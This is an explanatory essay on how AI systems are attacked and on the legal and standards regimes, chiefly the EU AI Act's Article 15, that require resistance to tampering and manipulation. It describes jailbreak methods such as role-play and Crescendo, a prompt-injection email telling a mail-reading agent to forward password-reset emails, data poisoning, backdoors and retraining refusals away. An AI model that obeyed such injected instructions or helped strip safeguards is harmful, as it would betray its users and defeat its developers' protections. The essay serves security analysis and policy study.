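# Requiring AI systems to resist tampering and manipulation, and verifying that they do

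## What it means for an AI system to resist tampering and manipulation

An AI system resists tampering and manipulation if it keeps behaving as intended while someone is trying to make it behave otherwise. Engineers have long built machines to withstand heat, dirt and worn parts, but resisting an attacker differs from this ordinary reliability because an attacker can adapt after a failed attempt. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks on systems that learn from data, and lawmakers have begun to make resistance to them a legal duty, most prominently in the European Union's AI Act.

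### How a trained model works, and where an attacker can reach it

Most current AI systems are built around a trained model, a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photo or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. Developers choose the function's general form, then run a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers in it, called weights, until the outputs fit a large body of example data. The weights determine what the model does, and they normally stay fixed after training, when the developers put the model to work on new inputs. Ordinary software around the model fetches the inputs, supplies any standing instructions and acts on the outputs. In a car, this software displays a recognised sign as a symbol on the dashboard. In an agent, which is an AI system that acts through tools such as a mailbox or a web browser, it sends messages.

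There are four places to attack an AI system: its inputs, its training data, its weights and the surrounding software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses finer categories, but its list of attacker capabilities includes control over each of these four. The list also includes the ability to query a deployed model and see its responses, which alone is enough for many attacks.

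The most important distinction between attacks is whether they change the system. Tampering alters the system through its training data, weights, code or configuration. Manipulation steers the system through inputs it is designed to accept, without changing it. Data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data to change what the model learns, is therefore tampering, even if the attacker never accesses the finished system.

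Official texts do not distinguish "tampering" from "manipulation". The European Commission's *Article 15*, the AI Act's provision on robustness and cybersecurity, lists attacks "trying to manipulate the training data set" among its threats. Vassilev and colleagues also write of attackers who manipulate training data. To tell which is meant, a reader of either text has to look at what the attacker targets, not at the verb.

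Some attacks involve both tampering and manipulation. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input, so an attacker may first poison the training data and later show the model the trigger. The whole attack is best treated as tampering, since an unaltered model would do nothing special with the trigger. Systems that keep learning after they are sold are harder to classify, because their inputs become training data. A user who feeds such a system a stream of skewed examples is manipulating it at first, but is tampering with it once the weights start to change.

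### Four cases

A system can be judged resistant only against a specified attacker. A threat model describes what that attacker wants, knows and can access. The table gives a threat model for each of four cases, which together cover most of the difficulties.

| Case | What the attacker wants | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctored road sign | A car's sign classifier to misread the sign | The classifier's inner workings, or only those of a similar public model | The surface of the sign |
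| An assistant talked out of its rules | An answer that the developer has forbidden | How the assistant replied to earlier attempts | The attacker's own side of the conversation |
| A hostile email | A mail-reading agent to act against its owner | That an agent probably reads the inbox | The text of one message |
| Retrained weights | A copy of the model without its safeguards | Everything about the model's structure and weights | The whole copy, code and configuration included |

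Only the retraining is tampering. The other three attackers use channels that the system's makers left open on purpose.

In a classic example, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and caused a classifier to label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They used a computer to search for a sticker pattern that worked across many photos of the sign, taken from different distances and angles, and limited the pattern to graffiti-like patches and printable colours. The stickers worked in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The researchers assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier (a white-box attack) but no access to the vehicle's systems.

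They had built that classifier themselves, however, and testing a model alone can overstate or understate how vulnerable the whole system is. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks of this kind on four commercial car models. The researchers could not see inside the cars' software, so they designed their stickers to fool public models and hoped the effect would carry over. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car, 28 had no effect, while some functions in some cars failed every time. This seems to be partly because once a car has recognised a sign, it stores the result until it has driven past. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while one who wants a false sign to show up needs to succeed only once. *T2I-Based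 Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a result that fits this pattern, in which a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign appeared on the displays of commercial vehicles in 97% of runs.

In the second case, the attacker is a user who gets a model to break its own rules through a prompt called a jailbreak. *Explained*, a newspaper primer by Kumari, describes the common methods: wrapping the request in a role-play, hiding it in odd spellings or a translation, or starting with innocent questions and gradually moving towards the forbidden one. Microsoft found that this last method, which it named Crescendo, could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. These methods require only the access that every user has, so the developer cannot simply block the attacker's access.

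Prompt injection occurs when a model reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail, and one message tells any AI assistant to forward all password-reset emails to an outside address. If the agent complies, the user is the victim of a prompt injection. The name recalls SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by telling the database which part is command and which part is data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that this remedy does not work for language models because they have no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Current defences all try to add one. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over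 growing AI prompt injection risks*, the NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate the problem.

The last case concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. Suppose a developer has trained such a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Someone then downloads it and trains it further on examples in which it complies. Because the original training produced the refusals by adjusting the weights, further training can remove them. The attacker has complete knowledge of the model, can make unlimited attempts in private, and has no account for the developer to suspend. It is not obvious what resistance would mean here. Perhaps the most a developer can do is ensure that removing the safeguards takes a lot of resources or ruins the model.

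### Noise and people who search

Natural robustness means that a system keeps performing under noise, faults and changed conditions that nobody intended. Adversarial robustness means that it keeps to correct or permitted behaviour when an attacker chooses the inputs. A system can have a lot of natural robustness and almost no adversarial robustness.

A classifier that fails on one input in a million, scattered at random, is very reliable for most purposes. A tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, and noise will cause one about once in a million uses. But the failure rate depends on who picks the inputs, because someone who searches for a bad input and finds one can make the same classifier fail every time by presenting that input repeatedly.

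Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found something close to this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), whose experiments launched the modern field. They took images that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to find the smallest pixel change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They called the results adversarial examples. The standard illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, is a photo of a panda that looks the same to a person before and after the change, but that the network classifies correctly only before it.

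Small changes crafted to fool a network can cause errors where larger random changes do not. Szegedy and colleagues made one small network misread every handwritten digit in its training set with crafted changes averaging 0.058, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network. Even under noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly readable to a person, they were still classified correctly about half the time.

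They suggested a possible explanation for why a network that does so well on ordinary images fails on others almost identical to them. The inputs that fool it may be so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to practically every normal image, a little as the rational numbers lie close to every point on a line. They said they did not understand the matter deeply. They also found that changes crafted to fool one network can fool another. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1, a second network, trained on an entirely separate set of digits, misread 43% of the altered images, against 2.7% for random noise of the same size. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a substitute network, which is what the researchers with the commercial cars were trying to do.

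The worry itself is older. Vassilev and colleagues trace poisoning back to attacks in 2006 on software that learned to recognise computer worms and in 2008 on spam filters. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in the handbook chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that algorithms which take over social functions must be "robust against manipulation". They gave the example of an airline luggage scanner, where somebody might search for a shape that, packed beside a pistol, stops the scanner from recognising the pistol. They remarked that this criterion was ordinary in information security, nearly the only one, but that machine learning journals seldom mentioned it. In the list that closes their discussion, they call the criterion "incorruptibility", which is slightly different because an incorruptible official refuses bribes but may still be deceived.

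### A claim about every input

A system resists all attacks if it still does what it should for every input an attacker could supply and every alteration an attacker could make. One counterexample refutes the claim that a system does this, and passed tests prove it only if they cover every case, which they never will. Even a tiny greyscale image like those handwritten digits, with 784 pixels and 256 shades for each, has about 10<sup>1888</sup> possible versions.

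Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a computer system is insecure but never that it is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but that record is equally consistent with a safe password and with nobody having tried to guess it. Mathematical proof does better than observation, but it relies on assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do, and it offers no protection against an attacker who violates them. This is a good reason to distrust the word "secure" when it comes without a threat model.

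If no observation can show that a system is secure, then none can show that a system is secure without a particular safeguard. Herley concludes that experience can always justify adding a countermeasure to the list but can never justify removing one, which should concern anyone who writes security requirements.

Jailbreak tests measure how well a model resists manipulation in practice. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models to look for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as reusable attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested cost $58. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. It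 rightly cautioned that this was "not a certificate of safety". A month earlier, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, had noted that by Anthropic's own account the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had jailbroken Fable 5 in single-turn conversations within hours and extended the attack to longer agent tasks within days.

The two findings do not conflict, because an automated toolkit searched one set of attacks and a team of specialists searched another. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and that the expert time needed to find them had risen for certain models. That increase is real progress, and a buyer or a regulator would want to know about it, but it does not show that any of those systems was free of universal jailbreaks.

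### Two meanings of "verifiable"

People who ask for verifiable resistance may want it to be possible to establish that the system resists tampering and manipulation, or they may want an outsider to be able to check the developer's claims about that resistance.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted a way to tell trustworthy assurance from hope, and they described trustworthy assurance as a procedure that will not call an AI safe unless it really is. Their definition does not depend on who runs the procedure. Software engineers who write assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is fit for its purpose, put more weight on checking. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* requires claims whose truth people can evaluate and arguments that rest on objective evidence. FAR.AI's leaderboard also supports checking, as it is meant to replace the labs' descriptions of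 their own safeguards with a measure that anyone can look up.

A developer can prove that a system resists attack without letting the public check the claim, or publish checkable evidence that falls short of proof. A carmaker might hold a valid proof that its sign classifier withstands every change of a certain size, but keep both the proof and the weights secret. The classifier's resistance is then established, but the public has to take the carmaker's word for it. Or an assistant's developer might publish 5,000 jailbreak prompts with the model's refusals and let anyone rerun them. Outsiders could confirm that the model refused all 5,000, but they still wouldn't know how it would respond to the next prompt. If the weights are open, anyone can inspect them and run any test on the model, so a claim about its scores is about as checkable as such claims get. Yet none of those tests can rule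 out an untried method of retraining the safeguards away with little compute.

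## The duty to resist attack in law and policy

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes resistance to attack a condition for selling AI systems, but only those classed as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in an annex, in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has other duties.

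### What Article 15 requires

Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no numerical thresholds. Paragraph 2 leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage, and it mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider has tested the system.

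Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Providers can achieve this through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later inputs.

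Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires systems to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use ..." by exploiting system vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take technical measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (which corrupts ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The two kinds of poisoning are tampering, and adversarial examples are manipulation. Jailbreaks and prompt injection are not listed, but the list is not exhaustive, and it describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the model "make a mistake", which is broad enough to cover both.

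### Terms that the Act leaves open

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) argues that the Act separates robustness from cybersecurity by cause, with accidents under robustness and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. The Act's "robustness" is therefore what machine learning researchers call natural robustness. Adversarial robustness is part of the Act's "cybersecurity", so the robustness paragraph does not include adversarial examples.

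The split is fairly new. The 2019 expert guidelines on which the Act builds put resistance to attack under "technical robustness", and the Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 draft. Recital 27 of the Act still follows the old scheme (recitals are introductory explanations in EU laws and are not strictly binding). The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 covers both accidental and deliberate threats. Nolte and colleagues point out that this causes a problem, because Article 42(2) of the AI Act accepts certificates under the Cybersecurity Act as evidence that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

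Separating the two by cause also gives odd results when nobody knows the cause. Suppose fans of a band cover a stop sign in stickers, and a classifier happens to misread it. This is a fault in the environment, so the classifier should have been "as resilient as possible" to it. If an attacker had computed the same sticker pattern, the provider would instead have had to make the classifier resilient against an unauthorised third party. The image is the same in both cases, so a tester cannot tell from it which standard applies. Paragraph 4 calls for both technical and organisational measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical ones, and Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must also take organisational measures against attacks.

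Most research on adversarial attacks tests models, but Article 15 applies to whole systems, including the sensors, databases, user interfaces and filters around the model. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results. This is difficult because components interact. In the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues attacked, for example, the memory for recognised signs seemed to affect which attacks worked, and separate scores for the classifier and the memory would not reveal this.

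The Act does not define accuracy and leaves the choice of metric to the provider. This also affects robustness, which researchers usually measure by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs with its accuracy on altered ones. Suppose a test set has 950 speed-limit signs and 50 stop signs. A classifier reads them all correctly, but after someone adds stickers it misreads 40 of the stop signs. Its overall accuracy drops from 100% to 96%, while its accuracy on stop signs drops from 100% to 20%. A provider could truthfully report either figure. Nolte and colleagues call for research on such "robustness hacking". They also note an unresolved dispute over whether making a model more robust makes it less accurate. If it does, a provider has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and the Act offers little guidance beyond its reference to an "appropriate balance".

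The Act also does not define "consistent" or "lifecycle". "Lifecycle" could mean the time a system spends in service or the whole span from design to decommissioning. The Act uses "lifetime" elsewhere, perhaps as a synonym. Nolte and colleagues suggest interpreting "consistent" as low variance, so that measured accuracy or robustness does not fluctuate much over time. Because a system can perform poorly with low variance, this requirement could only supplement the required level of accuracy or robustness.

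Low variance also depends on what the tester holds fixed. If a classifier's weights never change and a tester runs the same 1,000 attacks on it every month, its score will stay the same. If the tester instead uses the best attacks published by that month, the score will probably fall as attackers learn. Testing against current attacks makes more sense for a duty to resist attackers, but a product could then fall out of compliance without anyone changing it.

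### The four cases under Article 15

Article 15 does not apply directly to the case of the doctored road sign. For road vehicles and some other products, the Act leaves the details to sector-specific law, and lawmakers are to add equivalent requirements to that law later. Ordinary assistants and mail-reading agents are high-risk only if someone puts them to one of the listed uses. To see how Article 15 would apply to them, suppose that an employer uses an assistant to interview job applicants and an agent to sort the applications that arrive by email.

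The hostile email fits paragraph 5 best. Its sender is plainly an unauthorised third party who wants to change what the agent does. It also exploits a weakness specific to AI, which Nolte and colleagues propose defining as one that would disappear if the AI model were replaced with fixed rules written by people. An agent that sorted applications by a fixed rule, such as the job number in the subject line, would ignore any instructions in the message. A stolen mailbox password would work just as well against that agent, so it exploits an ordinary vulnerability.

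It is less clear whether a user who jailbreaks the assistant is an "unauthorised third party". Suppose an applicant talks the interviewing assistant into awarding top marks. On a narrow reading, the applicant is authorised, because the employer invited them to use the assistant and they used only the chat window. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of software and connected devices, gives this reading some support. It requires protection against manipulation "not authorised by the user", which treats the user as someone who gives permission, not as a possible attacker. On a broad reading, authorisation covers particular acts, and the employer allowed the applicant to answer questions, not to change how the assistant awards marks. Nolte and colleagues lean towards the broad reading, since they place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness.

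The broad reading seems better. Paragraph 5 lists adversarial examples, which people entitled to use a system can supply. A student, for example, might pad an essay with words chosen to fool an automatic marker. If being invited to use a system made someone authorised, many of these attacks would fall outside the duty. But even the broad reading probably does not cover an employer that persuades its own assistant to ignore the rules against discrimination, because the employer is the deployer rather than a third party. No court can settle this soon, because Article 15 does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

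Article 15 offers the least protection against the retraining of published weights. It applies to systems, and published weights are only a model. Someone who downloads and retrains them is also changing their own copy, often with the licence's permission. If that person builds a high-risk system from the result, Article 25 can make them its provider in place of the original one. The duty to resist attack then passes to the person who removed the safeguards, so it offers little protection if that person is the attacker.

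### A result or an effort

A successful attack on a high-risk system may put its provider in breach. The argument that it does starts from the opening of paragraph 5, under which high-risk systems "shall be resilient". The phrase is unqualified and applies to the system rather than to the provider's efforts. On this view, a system that an attacker has defeated was not resilient, so its provider is in breach however hard it tried to prevent the attack.

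The argument that providers owe only proportionate effort draws on the surrounding text. The required level of cybersecurity is "appropriate", the technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks, and measures against the listed attacks are required only "where appropriate". Article 8 ties compliance to the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 9 allows for some remaining risk. Nolte and colleagues favour a proportionate standard, arguing that nobody can anticipate every attack and that even a known attack may succeed because attackers keep adapting to defences.

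The text fits a compromise better than it fits either argument. The provider must achieve an appropriate level of resilience, not immunity. Suppose a provider carefully tests a medical-image classifier, and a month later someone defeats it with an unpublished method that would also have defeated comparable products. The classifier may well have had an appropriate level of resilience. If the attacker had instead used a ten-year-old method that most competing products withstand, the provider would be in breach no matter how hard its engineers had tried.

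Nolte and colleagues also think the Act is slightly stricter about accidents than about attacks, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but merely "resilient" to attacks. They suggest this is because providers have more control over accidents. The wording alone makes their reading doubtful, because "as possible" excuses a provider who could not have done better, while "resilient" by itself does not. Either way, much depends on where the appropriate level is set, which lawmakers have left to Commission guidelines and to technical standards such as the draft prEN 18282 on AI cybersecurity.

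### The 2026 amendment

In July 2026, lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, most of which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed use and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The stated reasons are late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up supervisory authorities.

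Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. One unit sold before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A provider could therefore launch a poorly protected hiring system in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

The amendment also added a shortcut. Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it falls within the Cyber Resilience Act and fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. The European Union set three conditions:

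- (a) the product must "fulfil the essential cybersecurity requirements" in the first part of the law's Annex I;
- (b) the manufacturer's own processes must meet the requirements in the second part of that annex;
- (c) "the achievement of the level of cybersecurity protection required under Article 15" of the AI Act "is demonstrated in the EU declaration of conformity".

Under condition (c), a provider can use the shortcut only if it shows that the system reaches the "appropriate level" required by Article 15, so it still has to work out what that level is. Asserting that the system reaches it is probably not enough, because the drafters wrote "demonstrated" and because, under recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A looser reading is possible, since manufacturers draw up the declaration of conformity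 themselves. The shortcut does not change the requirements on accuracy and robustness.

Conditions (a) and (b) do add some substance. Part I of the annex lists properties such as access control, a secure default configuration and a limited attack surface. Part II requires manufacturers to test their products regularly and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years.

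Most of this is familiar from ordinary software, but one requirement is hard to apply to AI. Products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", but image classifiers are known to have adversarial examples, and language models are known to sometimes follow injected instructions. Taken literally, the requirement would keep most such products off the market. Since it applies only "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, regulators will presumably limit it to specific flaws that somebody has found in the product. Even then, a manufacturer would have to decide what to do about a published jailbreak prompt that still works.

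The Cyber Resilience Act may matter more than Article 15 for the mail-reading agent, because it is not limited to high-risk uses. From 11 December 2027, a company that sells such an agent as an app will have to protect the user's data and commands from manipulation the user has not authorised, a description that fits what a hostile email does. The Act already requires manufacturers, since 11 September 2026, to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

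The amendment also contains a ban that deals with jailbreaks more directly than Article 15 does. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to systems built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without "significant technical modification", and if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably.

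Providers have to take foreseeable misuse into account, which under recital 12 includes foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards. The safeguards therefore have to withstand a user who jailbreaks an image generator, whether or not that user is a third party. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. If someone else retrains a provider's published weights, the provider can probably rely on the words "significant technical modification", although it is unclear how significant retraining is if a ready-made script can do it in an afternoon.

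### The most capable models

Article 55 applies to models themselves, but only to general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if a model's training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing, and must ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection. The accompanying recital lists the circumvention of safety measures among the threats, so Article 55 covers jailbreaks more clearly than Article 15 does.

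Nolte and colleagues note that general-purpose models have no matching duty of natural robustness, although noise and changed conditions affect them too. They also ask whether an "adequate" level is lower than an "appropriate" one. It might be, because a general-purpose model has so many uses that its risks are hard to determine. But the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions of the Act each use one word for both.

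The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers a way to demonstrate that they meet these obligations. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, described the code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Companies sign the code voluntarily, and its objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. Recital 41 of the 2026 amendment confirms that such codes give no presumption of conformity.

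Signatories commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking or attacks that fine-tune (retrain) the model. When they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, they must add a safety margin, partly because people may circumvent or deactivate the safeguards and testers may have missed some of what the model can do. In most cases they must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

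Signatories must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers, including insiders, their security measures should stop. This supplies part of a threat model. The measures must protect model weights from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. A model is exempt if it is less capable than some open-weight model, presumably because a thief would gain little.

The code is weaker on training data. Its provisions on risk analysis list reviews of the data "for indications of data poisoning or tampering" as one of eight examples of background research, alongside web searches and expert interviews. Signatories choose among these methods according to the risk, so the provisions do not require such a review.

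Signatories report all this to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market. The report must justify accepting the risks and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe the safeguards and their limitations, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This helps the AI Office check a developer's claims, and the office can ask for more samples. Signatories must also write a safety and security framework. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published example language for this framework, with a heading for the effectiveness of safeguards.

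For open-weight models, the code's commitment to secure the weights ends when the developer publishes them, which makes sense because there is nothing left to steal. The commitment to robust safeguards continues, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". This phrase could allow weaker safeguards for open models, because it is hard to make safeguards survive retraining, or it could require stronger ones, because a developer cannot repair copies that others have downloaded.

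The European Commission's rules on release support the higher bar. Signatories may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable after including the safety margin for deactivated safeguards. If a few hours of retraining would remove a model's refusals, its developer should assess it roughly as if it had none. If the model would be too dangerous without refusals, the developer would have to keep its weights private. For such a model, the code is more a condition on publishing the weights than a duty to make them resist retraining.

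### Beyond the European Union

Most official texts outside the EU are voluntary. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, which lists "secure and resilient" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. China's national cybersecurity standards committee released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025.

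The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) goes further than Article 15 in one respect, by naming indirect prompt injection, the technique behind the hostile email, among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The code has since contributed to a standard, ETSI EN 304 223. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), sets out the code's demands on particular parties. Developers should protect confidential training data and model weights proportionately. System operators should have disaster recovery plans that account for AI-specific attacks. Both should keep an inventory of their assets and check data and inputs.

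Two US states have passed binding laws for developers of the largest models: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Framework and status | Who is bound | What it demands | What evidence is owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, revised 2024, not legally binding | Governments that have endorsed them, as a political commitment | Systems that remain robust, secure and safe in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions | None for any particular system |
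| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2023, voluntary | Nobody; any organisation can adopt it | Systems that withstand adverse events, fail safely where necessary, and can resist and recover from attacks | An internal, documented evaluation of security and resilience |
| UK government's code, 2025, voluntary | Nobody; it is aimed mainly at developers and system operators | Secure infrastructure, checks on data and inputs, proportionate protection of weights | Nothing to a regulator |
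| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025, guidance | Nobody directly | Countermeasures against risks that include adversarial attacks, data poisoning and tampering with models | None under the framework; separate binding rules require security assessments of some public generative AI services |
| California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties limited to those with annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework that the developer follows, including how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer | The framework, a public report on each new model, and reports of critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days |
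| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models, broadly as in California | A published safety framework, broadly as in California | The framework, and reports of safety incidents to the state within 72 hours |

Only the two state laws impose duties on companies directly, and neither sets a level of resistance that a model must reach. California's law requires a developer to describe how it protects its unreleased weights and then follow that description. The state can check this by comparing the company's conduct with its published framework, which is much easier than judging whether a level of protection is "appropriate". But a developer with modest security plans can comply by carrying them out. Neither state law covers a small company that builds an email-reading agent on another developer's model, because that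 company has not trained a frontier model itself.

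## How standards turn the duty into checks

EU lawmakers set general requirements for products and leave engineers to work out what those requirements mean for each kind. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a technical standard and, if it accepts the result, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity: authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use it must show, without that presumption, that its system reaches the "appropriate" level Article 15 requires.

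The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists separate standards for accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and several other subjects. Each cited standard will have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements.

The Commission cited the first of these standards, EN 18286, in October 2026. It covers quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to control its own work. According to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, providers that apply the standard are presumed to conform with Article 17, the Act's provision on such systems. Article 15 has no such standard yet. A company that sells a hiring assistant can therefore have officially recognised procedures for testing it, but there is no recognised standard for how well the assistant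 should resist jailbreaks.

### Who carries out the assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that it meets its legal requirements. Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment.

For most of the listed uses, including employment and education, the provider assesses conformity alone, which the Act calls internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It uses its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. Then it signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to examine the AI system before it goes on sale, although authorities can investigate later.

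Biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need to be assessed by a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has approved. A provider of such a system can choose internal control, which means assessing the system itself, only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or substitutes written by the Commission. Otherwise a notified body examines the documentation. The notified body can demand further tests or run its own, and as a last resort it can access the trained model and its parameters.

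AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment required by that product's safety law. For many medical devices, this assessment already involves a notified body. Some product safety laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that some companies had hoped this option would also take their products out of the high-risk class, but that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 rule out that interpretation.

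For biometric systems, therefore, the more completely a provider follows the standards, including any on cybersecurity, the less likely an outsider is to examine the system. No outsider would examine the hiring assistant with or without a cybersecurity standard, so the standard only gives the provider firmer grounds for its own verdict. The provider knows the system best and risks a fine if its declaration is false, but it also profits from passing, so it matters a great deal who sets the pass mark.

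### The steps of the draft cybersecurity standard

The standard meant to support the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15 is still a draft, prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). It comes from a joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, and was released for comment in May 2026. The introduction, scope, contents list and many of the definitions are free to read. The requirements, in clauses 5 to 12, are in the paid text, which costs at least €149.80 according to the German catalogue entry (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but prEN 18282 is not yet a harmonised standard.

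The headings of the paid clauses show the order in which a provider works. Take the agent that sorts job applications arriving by email:

1. **Circumstances (clause 6).** The provider describes the system's context, its assets and the conditions in which it runs. Here it might record that any stranger can write to the inbox and that the agent can reject candidates.
2. **Vulnerabilities (clause 7).** The provider looks for weaknesses specific to AI. This agent's language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data.
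3. **Threats (clause 8).** The provider identifies who or what could exploit those weaknesses, such as an applicant who hides an instruction in white text in a CV.
4. **Risks (clause 9).** The provider decides which risks are relevant and which it will accept. The draft defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.
5. **Measures (clause 10).** The provider selects and implements protections.
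6. **Testing (clause 11).** The provider checks whether the protections work.
7. **Documentation (clause 12).** The provider records all of this, including what belongs in the instructions for use.

The early steps are important, even though they look like paperwork. If the provider decides at clause 9 that hidden instructions are not a relevant risk, it presumably does not have to take measures against them under clause 10 or test for them under clause 11. An assessor who starts with the test results will not notice the omission.

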